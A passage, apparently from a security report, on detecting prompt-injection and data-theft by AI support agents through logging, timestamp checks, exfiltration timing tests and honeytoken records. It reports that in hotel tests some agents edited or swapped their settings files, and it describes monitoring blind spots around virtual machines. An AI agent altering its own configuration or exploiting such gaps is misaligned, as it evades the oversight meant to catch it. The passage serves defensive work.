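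The support desk could log the customer number of whoever opened the ticket beside the customer number on each record the agent reads. Staff could then easily find mismatches and check whether the ticket involved two customers. In the forwarded-email case, the two numbers would match, so the company would also need to log the web addresses in outgoing replies.

Logs can also attribute requests to the wrong session. In the hotel tests, some agents used a settings file that belonged to another trial, and the server recorded their requests under that trial's name. As a result, one agent that had resisted an injection appeared to have obeyed it. Baig and colleagues found the error by comparing timestamps. To detect altered settings, they first searched for requests that used an unfamiliar file. This found 5 of the 12 cases, because the other 7 agents had edited the file they already had. Recording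 which hotel was active at each call revealed all 12.

Virtual machines such as Claude Cowork's create another blind spot for the security team. A tester can measure the effect by sending a planted secret out of the virtual machine and timing how long the team takes to notice. If the team doesn't notice until the next day, the company has to rely on limits that stop the data from leaving.

Fake secrets can also serve as alarms in the live system. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) connects its work on detecting stolen credentials to this older practice, known as honeytokens. No legitimate task needs a fake customer's record, so any request for one is suspicious even if the credential permits it. Suppose the support desk adds 400 fake customers to its 40,000 real ones. An attacker who reads 100 records at random has about a 63% chance of opening at least one fake, but an attacker who looks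 up a single person by name will almost certainly open none.
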